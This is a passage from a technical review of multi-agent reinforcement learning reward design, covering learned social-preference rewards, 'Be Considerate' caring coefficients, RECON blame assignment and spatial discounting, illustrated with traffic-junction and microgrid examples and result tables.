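The planner in *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) improved on DHC by changing communication instead of rewards. A robot contacts a neighbour only if hiding that neighbour from its view would change its next move. In the most crowded setting, the planner's success rate was 91% on the smaller map and 81% on the larger one, compared with 89% and 83% for CoRS. These two-point differences could easily be chance. CoRS achieved its results by changing only the training reward, without adding anything to the robots' communication.

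### Learning the reward rule from experience

CoRS needs the reward rule in advance. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent learn it. Agent i trains a model f_i to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies the model to another agent's data:

r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′)

During training, the agents receive one another's observations and actions but never one another's rewards, so agent i estimates them. It keeps a running total of the estimated rewards for each agent j, with older rewards counting less, and uses the totals in a neighbour term, such as a penalty for inequality. These totals reflect only past rewards, which can be misleading. In the game Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent that has just cleaned looks badly off even though it will soon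 have apples to eat. One version therefore adds agent i's own value estimate for j's position.

In Clean Up and Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best versions matched agents that saw the true rewards. With a penalty for inequality in Clean Up, they produced more in total than the agents with true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that more can grow, agents with the true rewards produced the most. Mohamed and colleagues note that the reward model was weakest in this game because large penalties involving a beam that agents can fire at one another dominated what it learned.

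This works best when all agents have the same reward function. If they don't, f_i predicts what agent i would receive in agent j's place, which may differ from what j receives.

### Leaving the kitchen fit for the next cook

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving the agent estimates of the others' own value functions. In the main version of "Be Considerate", where the others act only after the agent has finished, its reward for moving from state s to s′ is

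α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) if s′ is not a final state

α₁ r₁(s, a, s′) + γ α₂ F(s′) if s′ is a final state

where r₁ is its local reward. The weights α₁ and α₂, which are unrelated to spatial discounting, are "caring coefficients". The agent may be unsure what others want, so it has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). F can then be the average value of s′ over the list, the lowest value on the list, or the average with each value capped at its level in the starting state.

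The three differ in a test where six agents enter a grid at different points and all want to play with the same doll. With no added term, the first agent takes the doll away. With the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the cap, it doesn't move the doll, because any move would put the doll further from one of the agents.

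The capped version uses the starting state as its baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead. Its penalty averages the negative changes over several imagined value functions and ignores the positive ones.

Kitchen tests show what goes wrong if an agent judges others by its own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their method with one, modelled on Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks, in which the agent assumes that the next cook will be like itself. The table gives the extra steps for the agent first, then for the next cook.

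| Task | No added term | Next cook assumed to be like the agent | Next cook's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the peanut task, one step of cleaning is enough for the agent, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. In the salt task, the agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook takes longer to reach it. The term can also encourage help, as in the cookies task, where the agent turns on the oven for the next cook and saves them two steps.

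### Caring more about some agents than others

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues can also give each of the other agents its own coefficient. In their example, three agents walk to an exit, with a penalty of 1 per step. The shortest path crosses a garden belonging to agent 2, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1 always gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If its coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it walks through the garden. If the coefficient is 1, it walks around. If the coefficient is 10, it also builds a fence to keep agent 3 out, despite a penalty of 50, because agent 2's loss of 20 then counts as 200. The fence lowers the total reward, because it prevents a loss of only 20 but adds the penalty of 50 and the penalty for agent 3's extra steps.

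Weights can also depend on how well off the other agents are. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests counting only the worst-off agent, or giving larger weights to agents or groups with lower expected returns. Within a group, a voting method could combine the members' value functions into one. The paper does not test these options.

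Another version counts only whether others could start their tasks, not how much reward they would get. In one example, the agent has to put away a key that five others may need. As the weight on their access rises from 1 to 5 to 25, the share of them who can reach the key rises from 40% to 80% to 100%, and the agent walks further each time to put it away.

Networked agents usually act at the same time, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran one experiment in which two agents do so. Each agent has to make a box, and both need the only key to the workshop. At every step, the first agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

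| α₂ | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key after use | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the payoffs. Returning the key lowers the first agent's payoff by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first moves a loss of 8 from one agent to the other, so it requires a weight above 1 and leaves the total unchanged. In a version where the agents take turns and the first can also carry materials for the second, very high weights reduce the total because helping lowers the first agent's payoff by more than it raises the second's.

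The main version adds the term only in a final state, so if the others can expect only negative returns, the agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if finishing is possible, there is no discounting and every step has a negative reward. A traffic signal has no final state, so it would need the version for simultaneous action.

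In almost all these tests, the agent knew exactly what the others valued. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not address how an agent would obtain realistic value functions, and they warn that inaccurate ones could lead the agent to do harm while appearing considerate.

### Splitting the blame for joint harm

Sometimes no single agent causes the harm. One robot carrying a large shelf down a warehouse corridor leaves room for people to pass, but several at once block the way. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides the penalty for such joint side effects among the robots, using an algorithm called RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors).

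The neighbours in this name are states, not robots. A counterfactual neighbour of the current state differs from it only in shared features the robots can change, such as the sizes of the shelves they carry. The robots' positions stay the same. For robot i, the algorithm considers only features i controls. The robots are not on a graph, and a robot's blame does not depend on which robots are next to it.

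The robots do not work out their own shares either. Each first plans for its own task. A central process, which knows the penalty for every joint state, then calculates the harm from the combined plans and divides it, and the robots plan again. If R(s) is the joint penalty in state s, robot i's share B_i is

b_i(s) = ½ × [R* + ε + R(s) − min over s′ of R(s′)]

B_i(s) = R(s) × b_i(s) / (sum of b_k(s) over all robots k)

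The minimum is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing its own features. R* is the largest possible joint penalty, which keeps shares from becoming negative. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In one example, columns of cars from junctions A and D jam B only in combination, adding 8 cars to its queue. If R* is also 8, both junctions have b = ½ × (8 + 8) = 8, so each receives a penalty of 4. These penalties add up to the harm, whereas difference rewards give each junction a penalty of the full 8. But the smaller penalty can be too weak. If each junction gains 5 by releasing its cars, the total is 10 − 8 = 2 when both release and 5 when only one does. With a penalty of 4, each junction still gains 1 by releasing, so both do. A penalty of 8 would make one of them hold back.

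The formula also penalises bystanders. Suppose junction E has no effect on B. Its b is ½ × 8 = 4, so its share of the 8 is 1.6, and A and D get 3.2 each. With 98 such bystanders, A's share falls to about 0.16. RECON attaches each share to the state the robot was in, so a bystander could learn to avoid a harmless state.

A stricter test of responsibility would exclude E. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent is responsible for an outcome if adding its behaviour to that of some group of other agents, possibly an empty one, changes the outcome from avoidable to certain. A and D pass this test, and would still pass if either column alone would cause the full jam, a case in which difference rewards penalise nobody. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could be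 added, would assign 4 of the 8 cars to A, 4 to D and none to E. But computing it requires considering every combination of agents, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule it out for systems with hundreds of robots.

The size of a share matters less in RECON than in an ordinary neighbour term, because the robots put their task first and use the penalty only to choose among plans that are equally good for the task, or nearly so if the designer allows some slack. Without slack, junction A would still release its traffic, because that is the best plan for its own queue. RECON also assumes that no robot's actions affect another's movements or task reward, so it suits harm to outsiders, such as people in a corridor, but not queues that junctions pass on to each other.

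Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated warehouse robots, kitchen robots and underwater robots that can damage coral. RECON reduced the joint penalty more than difference rewards or an adapted version of Be Considerate did, even though only half the robots changed their plans. For 100 warehouse robots, RECON took about 12 minutes to compute, compared with 10 for difference rewards and 9 for the adapted version. The kitchen simulation took more than three hours.

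Two real robots were also tested on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The table gives the average share of harmful states the robots encountered.

| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Difference rewards | 38.9% |
| Adapted Be Considerate | 46.8% |
| RECON with a learned penalty model | 10.3% |

The learned model extends the penalties to states that did not arise under the original plans. Robots reach such states when they change their plans, and the basic algorithm has no penalties there. As described, the other methods had no such model. The version of difference rewards in these tests also compared each robot with its worst alternative, while RECON uses the best one. It is therefore unclear from the robot test how much of the improvement came from the way RECON splits the blame.

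## Discounting over distance and time

A's release adds 4 cars to C's queue, but PED-DQN leaves them out if an agent's peers are only its immediate neighbours. A larger group of peers would include C, but the designer would then have to decide where the group ends. Spatial discounting counts every agent on the network and reduces its weight with each link of distance, so the designer doesn't have to set a boundary.

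### The combined return

In the version of Chu and colleagues, agent i learns to maximise

R_i(t) = sum over τ ≥ t of γ^(τ−t) × [sum over all agents j of α^d(i,j) × r_j(τ)]

where d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path between i and j. The spatial discount factor α does for links what γ does for time steps. Agent i's own reward is at distance 0 and always has a weight of 1. For junction A, B's reward has a weight of α and C's a weight of α².

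With α = 0, agent i is selfish and counts only its own reward. With α = 1, all agents maximise the same sum, which is the global reward with its credit assignment problem. Between these limits, the agents have different objectives, since A gives its own queue a weight of 1 and B's a weight of α, while B does the reverse. Leaving time aside, suppose an agent can gain g by imposing a loss of h on an agent d links away. It will do so whenever g is larger than α^d × h, even if g is smaller than h and the total reward falls. At α = 0.9, a loss one link away counts at 90%, so few actions that lower the total are worthwhile for the agent, but a loss ten links away counts at only 35%.

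The combined return includes other agents' rewards without subtracting a reference point, so B's whole queue enters A's reward, including cars that A never sent. Like the rush-hour traffic in the earlier examples, those cars add noise but don't bias A's choice. Chu and colleagues use advantage actor-critic, which removes some of this noise. It trains an estimate of the combined return and reinforces an action according to how far the sampled return exceeds that estimate, so A's own estimate serves as the reference point.

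The same weights also work with changes in performance:

r̃_i(t) = r_i(t) + sum over j ≠ i of α^d(i,j) × Δ_j(t)

Spatial discounting is the general neighbour term with w_ij = α^d(i,j). The weight for each pair of agents is constant, so it doesn't change how the reference points behave. With α and γ both at 0.9, the counterfactual difference penalises A's release by 0.9 × 7.2 + 0.81 × 3.24 = 9.10, compared with 10.44 without spatial discounting. The plain one-step difference penalises it by only 1.01, and a potential-based term still adds nothing. Temporal-difference errors from fixed estimates still rank A's actions in the same order as reward levels do.

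### When junction A holds back

If A releases its traffic, B loses 8 one step later and one link away, and C loses 4 two steps later and two links away. A's combined return from releasing is therefore

6 − 8αγ − 4(αγ)²

and its return from holding is 2. Holding is better if (αγ)² + 2αγ > 1, which means that αγ must exceed √2 − 1, or about 0.414. At γ = 0.9, this requires an α above 0.46.

| α, with γ = 0.9 | A's return from releasing | A's best choice |
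|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Release |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | Release |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | Hold |
| 0.9 | −3.10 | Hold |
| 1 | −4.44 | Hold |

The threshold is this low only because A gains little by releasing. If A's private gain were 9 instead of 4, holding would still be better for the three junctions together, because the discounted harm, 10.44, exceeds that gain. But A would hold only if α were above 0.89. At α = 0.75, it would count the harm as 7.2 and release.

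The threshold applies to the product of α and γ, so a low γ can make A release even if α is 1. With γ = 0.4, a release has a total discounted value of 2.16 across the three junctions, because the harm arrives later than A's gain and is discounted more.

### Two discounts on the same harm

Harm that spreads one link per step reaches an agent d links away after d steps. The combined return multiplies this harm by γ^d for the delay and by α^d for the distance, giving (αγ)^d. With both factors at 0.9, harm five links away counts at 35%. The agent's objective differs from social welfare only in the spatial factor α, since social welfare also discounts by γ and would count the same harm at 59%.

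If harm takes k steps to cross a link, its weight at distance d is (αγ^k)^d. In the traffic experiments of Chu and colleagues, a step lasts five seconds and γ is 0.99. If cars need 30 seconds to reach the next junction, k is 6, and with α = 0.9 each link multiplies the weight by about 0.85.

A weight that shrinks with distance does not necessarily keep an agent's attention close to home, because the number of agents grows with distance. On a large square grid, 4d agents lie exactly d links away. The total weight on all other agents is

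sum over d ≥ 1 of 4d × α^d = 4α / (1 − α)²

At α = 0.9, other agents' rewards have a total weight of 360, compared with 1 for the agent's own reward. The four immediate neighbours contribute only 3.6 of that total. The distances that contribute most are nine links (36 agents) and ten links (40 agents), at 13.9 each. The total falls to 48 at α = 0.75 and to 8 at α = 0.5.

The sum has few terms in a small network. On a 5 × 5 grid with α = 0.9, the other 24 junctions have a total weight of 18.5 for the centre junction and 15.8 for a corner junction. Both totals are much closer to the 24 of a common objective than to the 0 of a selfish one.

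### Traffic signals in 2019

Chu, Wang and colleagues had already used spatial discounting, with α = 0.75, in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019). They discounted the rewards of all other junctions. They also multiplied the observed states of immediate neighbours by α before passing them to the agent's neural network, which changes the agent's input but not its objective.

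They compared these agents with similar ones trained on the undiscounted global reward, and with a fixed rule that always gives green to the largest approaching flow. On a simulated 5 × 5 grid at peak hour, the average score over ten test runs was −414 for the discounted agents, −845 for the undiscounted ones and −972 for the fixed rule. The table shows the results for a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco.

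| Monaco, 2019 | Discounted agents | Undiscounted agents | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue (cars) | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Average delay at a junction (seconds per car) | 23.5 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| Average delay per trip (seconds) | 114 | 165 | 144 |

The Monaco reward was based only on queues, but the discounted agents also had the shortest delays. Chu and colleagues suggest that under the other two methods, upstream junctions maximised their own flow and congested the centre. The undiscounted agents' reward covered the whole network, so if this explanation is right, they failed to learn the behaviour their reward favoured.

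However, the discounted agents also received their neighbours' latest policies as an input, and the undiscounted agents did not. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from α.

### Voltage control with PowerNet

*PowerNet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to microgrids, small power grids that can run disconnected from the main one. Every 0.05 seconds, each generator picks one of ten voltage settings. It earns a reward of up to 0.05 for keeping its output close to the reference voltage, loses reward if the output is more than 5% off, and receives −10 if the output is far out of range.

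Chen and colleagues allow the weight to be any function of distance from 0 to 1, where distance can be physical or a number of links. Their example is a cut-off, with a weight of 1 for agents up to D links away and 0 for all others. With D = 1, junction A would count B's loss in full and ignore C's, so releasing would be worth 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 at γ = 0.9. With D = 2, it would be worth −4.44, as under the common objective. A cut-off never understates harm to agents within D links, but it ignores any effect on agents farther away.

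In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used α^d instead of the cut-off. They tuned α to 1 for a microgrid with 6 generators and to 0.7 for one with 20. They explain that the generators in the small grid are tightly connected, while in the larger grid a lower α reduces the effect of distant generators. The table gives average scores over 20 test episodes with random changes in electrical load.

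| Generators | Load changes | PowerNet | Best other learning method | Learners without communication | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.206 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 25% | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.205 | 0.134 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.447 | 0.642 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.740 | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.598 |

PowerNet's lead is clear only on the larger grid, which has 20 generators. A single central agent controlling all the generators also did nearly as well as PowerNet on the small grid, but its training did not converge on the larger one.

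This pattern is consistent with discounting helping in larger networks, but PowerNet also includes a new way for agents to communicate and a rule that smooths their actions. Its lead on the small grid can't come from discounting, since α was 1 there. Chen and colleagues report no test with 20 generators in which only α changes.

### Which discount worked best

In 2020, Chu and colleagues came closer to isolating α by tuning it separately for each of six kinds of agent, choosing from 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. All six kinds trained on the combined return, so "independent" in their experiments means only that the agents did not communicate.

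Two of the four tasks were traffic control, on a 5 × 5 grid and on 28 junctions in Monaco. Each junction's local reward was minus the total queue on its incoming lanes. The other two tasks involved a platoon of eight cars driving in a line for a minute. Each car tried to keep a 20-metre gap and match a target speed, and chose every 0.1 seconds how strongly to react to the car ahead. In the "catch-up" task, the first car started with a gap three or four times the target length. In the "slow-down" task, the whole platoon had to brake gradually from a high speed.

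| Agents | 5 × 5 grid | Monaco | Catch-up | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average their value networks with neighbours (ConseNet) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| See neighbours' policies (FPrint) | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Learned communication (DIAL) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned communication (CommNet) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned communication (NeurComm) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

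Agents with learned communication did best without discounting, except for two of the three methods in Monaco. The other agents did best with some discounting in every task except catch-up, which Chu and colleagues rank as the easiest. In catch-up, the choice of α made little difference to learning. In the harder tasks, a suitable α gave independent learners much better policies and steadier training.

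The best values were all 0.8 or higher. Chu and colleagues explain that the discounted problem has to stay similar to the original one, because the original objective is the one that counts. None of the candidate values was 0, so these experiments compare discounted rewards with a common objective and do not test selfish agents. In the platoon tasks, the local rewards also already include part of the externality, because every car receives a penalty of 1,000 if any two collide.

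After tuning α, Chu and colleagues tested each trained policy in 50 new episodes. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Agents, each at their best α | 5 × 5 grid | Monaco | Catch-up | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −160 | −370 | −262 | −2,209 |
| ConseNet | −188 | −529 | −420 | −1,038 |
| FPrint | −156 | −359 | −58 | −698 |
| DIAL | −214 | −339 | −246 | −1,112 |
| CommNet | −165 | −263 | −96 | −951 |
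| NeurComm | −136 | −226 | −95 | −935 |

On the grid, independent learners with α = 0.9 slightly outperformed two of the three communication methods. In Monaco, all three communication methods outperformed the independent learners, although part of their advantage came from blocking short entry roads. FPrint performed best in both platoon tasks, with no discounting in catch-up and mild discounting in slow-down. Even with α tuned, independent learners crashed in all 50 test episodes of the slow-down task, compared with 8 for FPrint and 13 for NeurComm.

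### Why a changed goal can be easier to learn

Discounting distant rewards reduces the noise in an agent's training signal, but it also reduces the measured effect of the agent's own actions. In the three-junction example, suppose A is in the middle of a grid of 10,000 junctions, with B and C one and two links away. As in the earlier example of 100 junctions, each junction's score varies by 5 cars independently of A's choice. The last column shows how many times A must try each action to detect the difference between them at two standard errors, ignoring temporal discounting.

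| α | Noise in A's combined reward | Gain from holding | Tries of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 8 | 31,250 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 6.44 | 440 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 4.96 | 170 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 3.56 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 560 |
| 0.4 | 7 | −0.16 | Learns to release |

Lowering α to about 0.7 reduces noise faster than it reduces the effect A needs to detect. Lowering it further reduces the effect faster than the noise, and below 0.41 A learns the wrong action, however much experience it has. The best α depends on the size of the harm and how far away it occurs, so 0.7 is not a general recommendation.

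The number of junctions cannot fully explain the 2020 results. In the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, discounting hardly changes the result of the same calculation, which is 78 tries at α = 1, 75 at 0.9 and 78 at 0.8. Chu and colleagues give another reason. An agent's value estimate uses local information, so it can predict and subtract part of the rewards of nearby agents, but little of the rewards of distant ones. If A's estimate removed all the variation at A and its four neighbours but none further away, discounting would have a clearer benefit, with 63, 54 and 49 tries at the same values of α.

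This also helps explain why agents with learned communication can do without the discount over distance. In NeurComm, each agent passes on a summary of what it has received, so information about an agent d links away arrives d − 1 steps late. This lets the value estimate account for distant queues too. The effects of actions also spread one link per step, so the information can keep up with them.

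Another difficulty is that all the agents are learning at once. A distant agent can change its policy between one update and the next, which changes the rewards around it. With α below 1, these shifts have less influence on A's training.

Spatial discounting still includes some rewards that A could not have affected. For example, it counts an agent's rewards from the first ten steps even if that agent is ten links away and A's actions cannot reach it in that time. Le and Ta's filter excludes such rewards without giving less weight to later harm.

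### When distant agents barely matter

The agents in these experiments learned better when distant rewards counted for less. Qu and colleagues approach the matter from theory and ask how much an agent loses by leaving distant agents out altogether. Let Q_i(s, a) be the expected return of agent i's local reward, given the states and actions of all agents. If two situations are identical for every agent within κ links of i, and differ only further away, then

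|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s′, a′)| ≤ c × ρ^(κ+1)

for some constant c and some ρ below 1. Qu and colleagues call this exponential decay. It means that the influence of distant agents shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each link.

The property holds with ρ = γ if rewards are bounded, effects spread one link per step and each agent chooses actions based only on its own state. If two situations differ only at agents more than κ links from agent i, the difference cannot reach i before step κ + 1, so i's expected rewards before that step are the same in both. Later rewards can differ, but their discounted total is at most r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), where rewards range from 0 to r̄.

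This guarantee is weak if γ is close to 1. As a share of the full range of possible returns, the bound is γ^(κ+1). On a 5 × 5 grid, opposite corners are eight links apart. If the value estimate for a corner junction excludes only the opposite corner, κ is 7, and at γ = 0.99 the bound still allows an error of 0.99⁸, or 92% of the range. Reducing the bound to 1% would require a κ of 458 at γ = 0.99, or 43 at γ = 0.9.

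Decay is faster if the effects of the system's past fade quickly. Suppose the probabilities of agent i's local states and actions approach their long-run values from any starting point, with the remaining gap multiplied by μ at each step. Then ρ falls from γ to γμ. With μ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, ρ is about 0.5, and a handful of links is enough for a small error. Light traffic may behave like this. A saturated road network probably doesn't, because its queues persist, and junctions delay one another most in saturated networks.

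Exponential decay allows each agent to use a truncated value estimate, which depends only on states and actions within κ links and has an error of at most cρ^(κ+1). To improve its policy, agent i then adds up the truncated estimates of all agents within κ links, including its own, with equal weights. This weighting resembles Chen and colleagues' cut-off more than discounting by α^d.

Truncation and spatial discounting therefore have different justifications. An agent can ignore distant rewards and still pursue the global objective if its actions hardly affect those rewards. This argument does not justify counting an immediate neighbour's loss at 90%, because the agent's actions clearly affect that neighbour. The justification for α^d is experimental evidence that it makes learning easier.

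With enough training, Qu and colleagues' algorithm gets close to a point where no small policy change improves the average reward. The remaining error is proportional to both ρ^(κ+1) and 1/(1 − γ)⁵, which is 100,000 at γ = 0.9. Such a point can be a local optimum, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agents getting stuck with poor policies.

A larger κ reduces the error but quickly requires much more memory. If each agent has ten states and two actions, a table for one agent and its four neighbours on a grid needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, entries. With κ = 2 there are 13 agents, and the table needs about 8 × 10¹⁶. In a line of junctions, κ = 2 includes only five agents. In a network where every agent is linked to every other, truncation does not make the table any smaller.

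### Policies that depend on one another

*Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where an agent can ignore distant rewards without any error, whereas exponential decay gives an approximation. The agents' policies are coupled, so each agent's behaviour depends on its own policy parameters and those of all agents within κ_p links. If agent i changes its parameters, agents up to κ_p links away act differently. Their actions affect rewards one link further out, so agent i needs only the rewards of agents within κ_p + 1 links. With κ_p = 2 on a large grid, it needs the rewards of 24 other agents.

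The result is exact because Dai and colleagues assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so agents affect one another's rewards but not one another's states. In their example of radio links, each link's state is its transmission power. A stronger signal interferes with neighbouring links but doesn't change their power settings, so the harm doesn't spread beyond those neighbours. Dai and colleagues also cite traffic signals as a motivation for coupled policies, but cars that leave A join the queue at B, which breaks the assumption. If the assumption held in the three-junction example, the chain from A through B to C could not exist.

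Agents still have to know the parameters of others several links away. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's parameters and updates it through messages from its immediate neighbours. Dai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values and that the policies converge in the sense that the gradient of the objective goes to zero. An agent needs only local rewards, but the messages grow with the size of the network because they include parameters for every agent.

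### Continuous states and actions

*Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends truncation to continuous quantities such as voltage or speed, whose values can't all be listed in a table. It replaces the table with a fixed number of features computed from the agent's neighbourhood.

They also work out what happens to the decay rate when agents can see further. If each policy uses the states of agents up to κ_π links away, a disturbance can travel κ_π + 1 links in one step, because a distant agent can see it and react at once. The guaranteed rate is then

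ρ = γ^(1/(κ_π+1))

At γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 if agents see only themselves and about 0.95 if they also see their immediate neighbours. Wider observation can help agents coordinate, but it weakens the guarantee that distant agents don't matter.

Wang and colleagues separate two errors that come from ignoring distant agents. One is the error in each value estimate, which shrinks by a factor of ρ for every link added to its radius. The other comes from leaving distant agents' rewards out of the total, and it depends on how many such agents there are. If no agent has more than Δ links, the number of agents can grow by a factor of Δ − 1 with each link of distance. Decay has to outpace this growth, so their theorem requires

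(Δ − 1) × ρ < 1

In a line, Δ is 2 and any ρ below 1 is enough. With four links per agent, ρ must be below 1/3, which the guaranteed rate achieves only if γ is very low. Otherwise, decay that fast is an extra assumption. Even with ρ = 0.25, extending the neighbourhood by one link reduces the bound on the error from omitted rewards by only a quarter, while the error in each value estimate falls by three quarters.

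Qu and colleagues did not need this condition because they maximise the average reward, in which each omitted agent's reward has a weight of only 1/n. But agent i's effect on its own neighbourhood is also divided by n, so in a large network a small error in the average can still be large compared with the effect the agent is trying to learn.

The condition is stricter than necessary for a square grid, where only 4d agents are at distance d and, for any ρ below 1, ρ^d eventually shrinks faster than that number grows. The condition matters for networks that branch like a tree, where four links per agent can mean 4 × 3^(d−1) agents at distance d. Spatial discounting has the same problem on such a network. At α = 0.9, the total weight of the agents at each distance is 2.7 times that of the agents one link closer, so the most distant agents dominate the combined return. Only an α below 1/3 would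 keep the total weight bounded as the tree grows, and with an α that low, junction A would release its traffic.

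## Setting the weight on neighbours' losses

Spatial discounting derives every weight from one number, α, so all agents at the same distance get the same weight. A designer can instead choose a weight for each pair of agents by hand, or have an algorithm learn the weights during training.

### Weights set by hand

On a simulated 3 × 3 grid of junctions, Bao and Liu (2019), in *Spatial Influence-aware Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation System*, gave each junction n the reward

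r_n = −F(X_n) − sum over neighbours m of w_nm × F(X_m)

F(X_n) is the sum of the squares of the four queues at junction n, and w_nm is the "social tie weight" that n places on neighbour m. The sum of a junction's weights is its "Selfish Index", a confusing name because a higher index makes the junction less selfish. Bao and Liu found that the network's total score rose as the weights increased, but they show this only in a plot for one small grid and did not look for the point at which higher weights start to do harm.

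The three junctions show how a weight can be too low or too high. The formula includes only immediate neighbours, so A's reward includes B's loss, which is 7.2 at γ = 0.9, but not C's. If A gains 4 by releasing its traffic, it holds only if its weight on B is above 0.56. At a lower weight it still releases, even though the total harm is 10.44. If A gained 11 instead, releasing would be better for the three junctions together, but a weight above 1.53 would make A hold.

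A weight of 10.44 / 7.2 = 1.45 would give the right choice however much A gained, because the extra 0.45 makes up for C's missing loss. This works only while the losses at B and C stay in proportion. When C can absorb the cars without a queue, 1.45 is too high.

Squaring the queues also makes the penalty depend on how busy the neighbour already is. Eight extra cars add 64 to F in an empty lane and 224 in a lane that already holds ten.

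Tuning by trial and error, as with CoRS, has to start again for each system.

### How much weight is enough

In a simple game, the payoffs determine the smallest weight sufficient for cooperation. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The game's "self-interest level" is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation is still the best choice for all of them.

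In the prisoner's dilemma from the PED-DQN experiments, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a player weights its own payoff by s and the other player's by 1 − s. Against a cooperator, it then gets 3 for cooperating and 4s for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4(1 − s) for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases if s is below 3/4, so the other player's payoff must have more than a third of the weight of the player's own. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change this threshold, whereas MATE's token would have to grow tenfold.

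Longer games have to be studied by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents selfishly and then lowered s in stages. The table gives the average total reward over five training runs.

| Share kept | Weight on each other agent, relative to own | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 208 | |
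| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, raising the weight from a third to 0.4 nearly doubled the total, and further increases did not raise it. In Clean Up, the best weight was 0.5, and one of the five runs became unstable when agents kept very little of their own reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent can more easily learn the effects of its actions when it keeps more of its own reward.

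The threshold also depends on what the agents have learned before. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at a slightly lower weight than agents that had first learned to be selfish, but they learned more slowly at that weight than at the recommended one. A weight that is enough to establish cooperation may therefore be too small once agents have learned to be selfish.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Selfish agents also gained from eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone, because eating them makes more of them grow. The game therefore had little of the conflict between private and collective interest that its designers intended, which left little for the weight to correct. Sharing probably just made each agent's own reward harder to learn from.

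### Shares that sum to one

Learning to Share (LToS), the method of Yi and colleagues, replaces the fixed weights with shares that change as conditions change. Agent i keeps a share w_ii of its local reward and gives a share w_ij to each neighbour j. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The agent then trains on what it has kept plus what it has received:

r̃_i = w_ii r_i + sum over neighbours j of w_ji r_j

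B's loss enters A's reward through w_BA, which B sets by giving A part of its own reward. With a social tie weight, the designer instead decides how much B's reward counts in A's.

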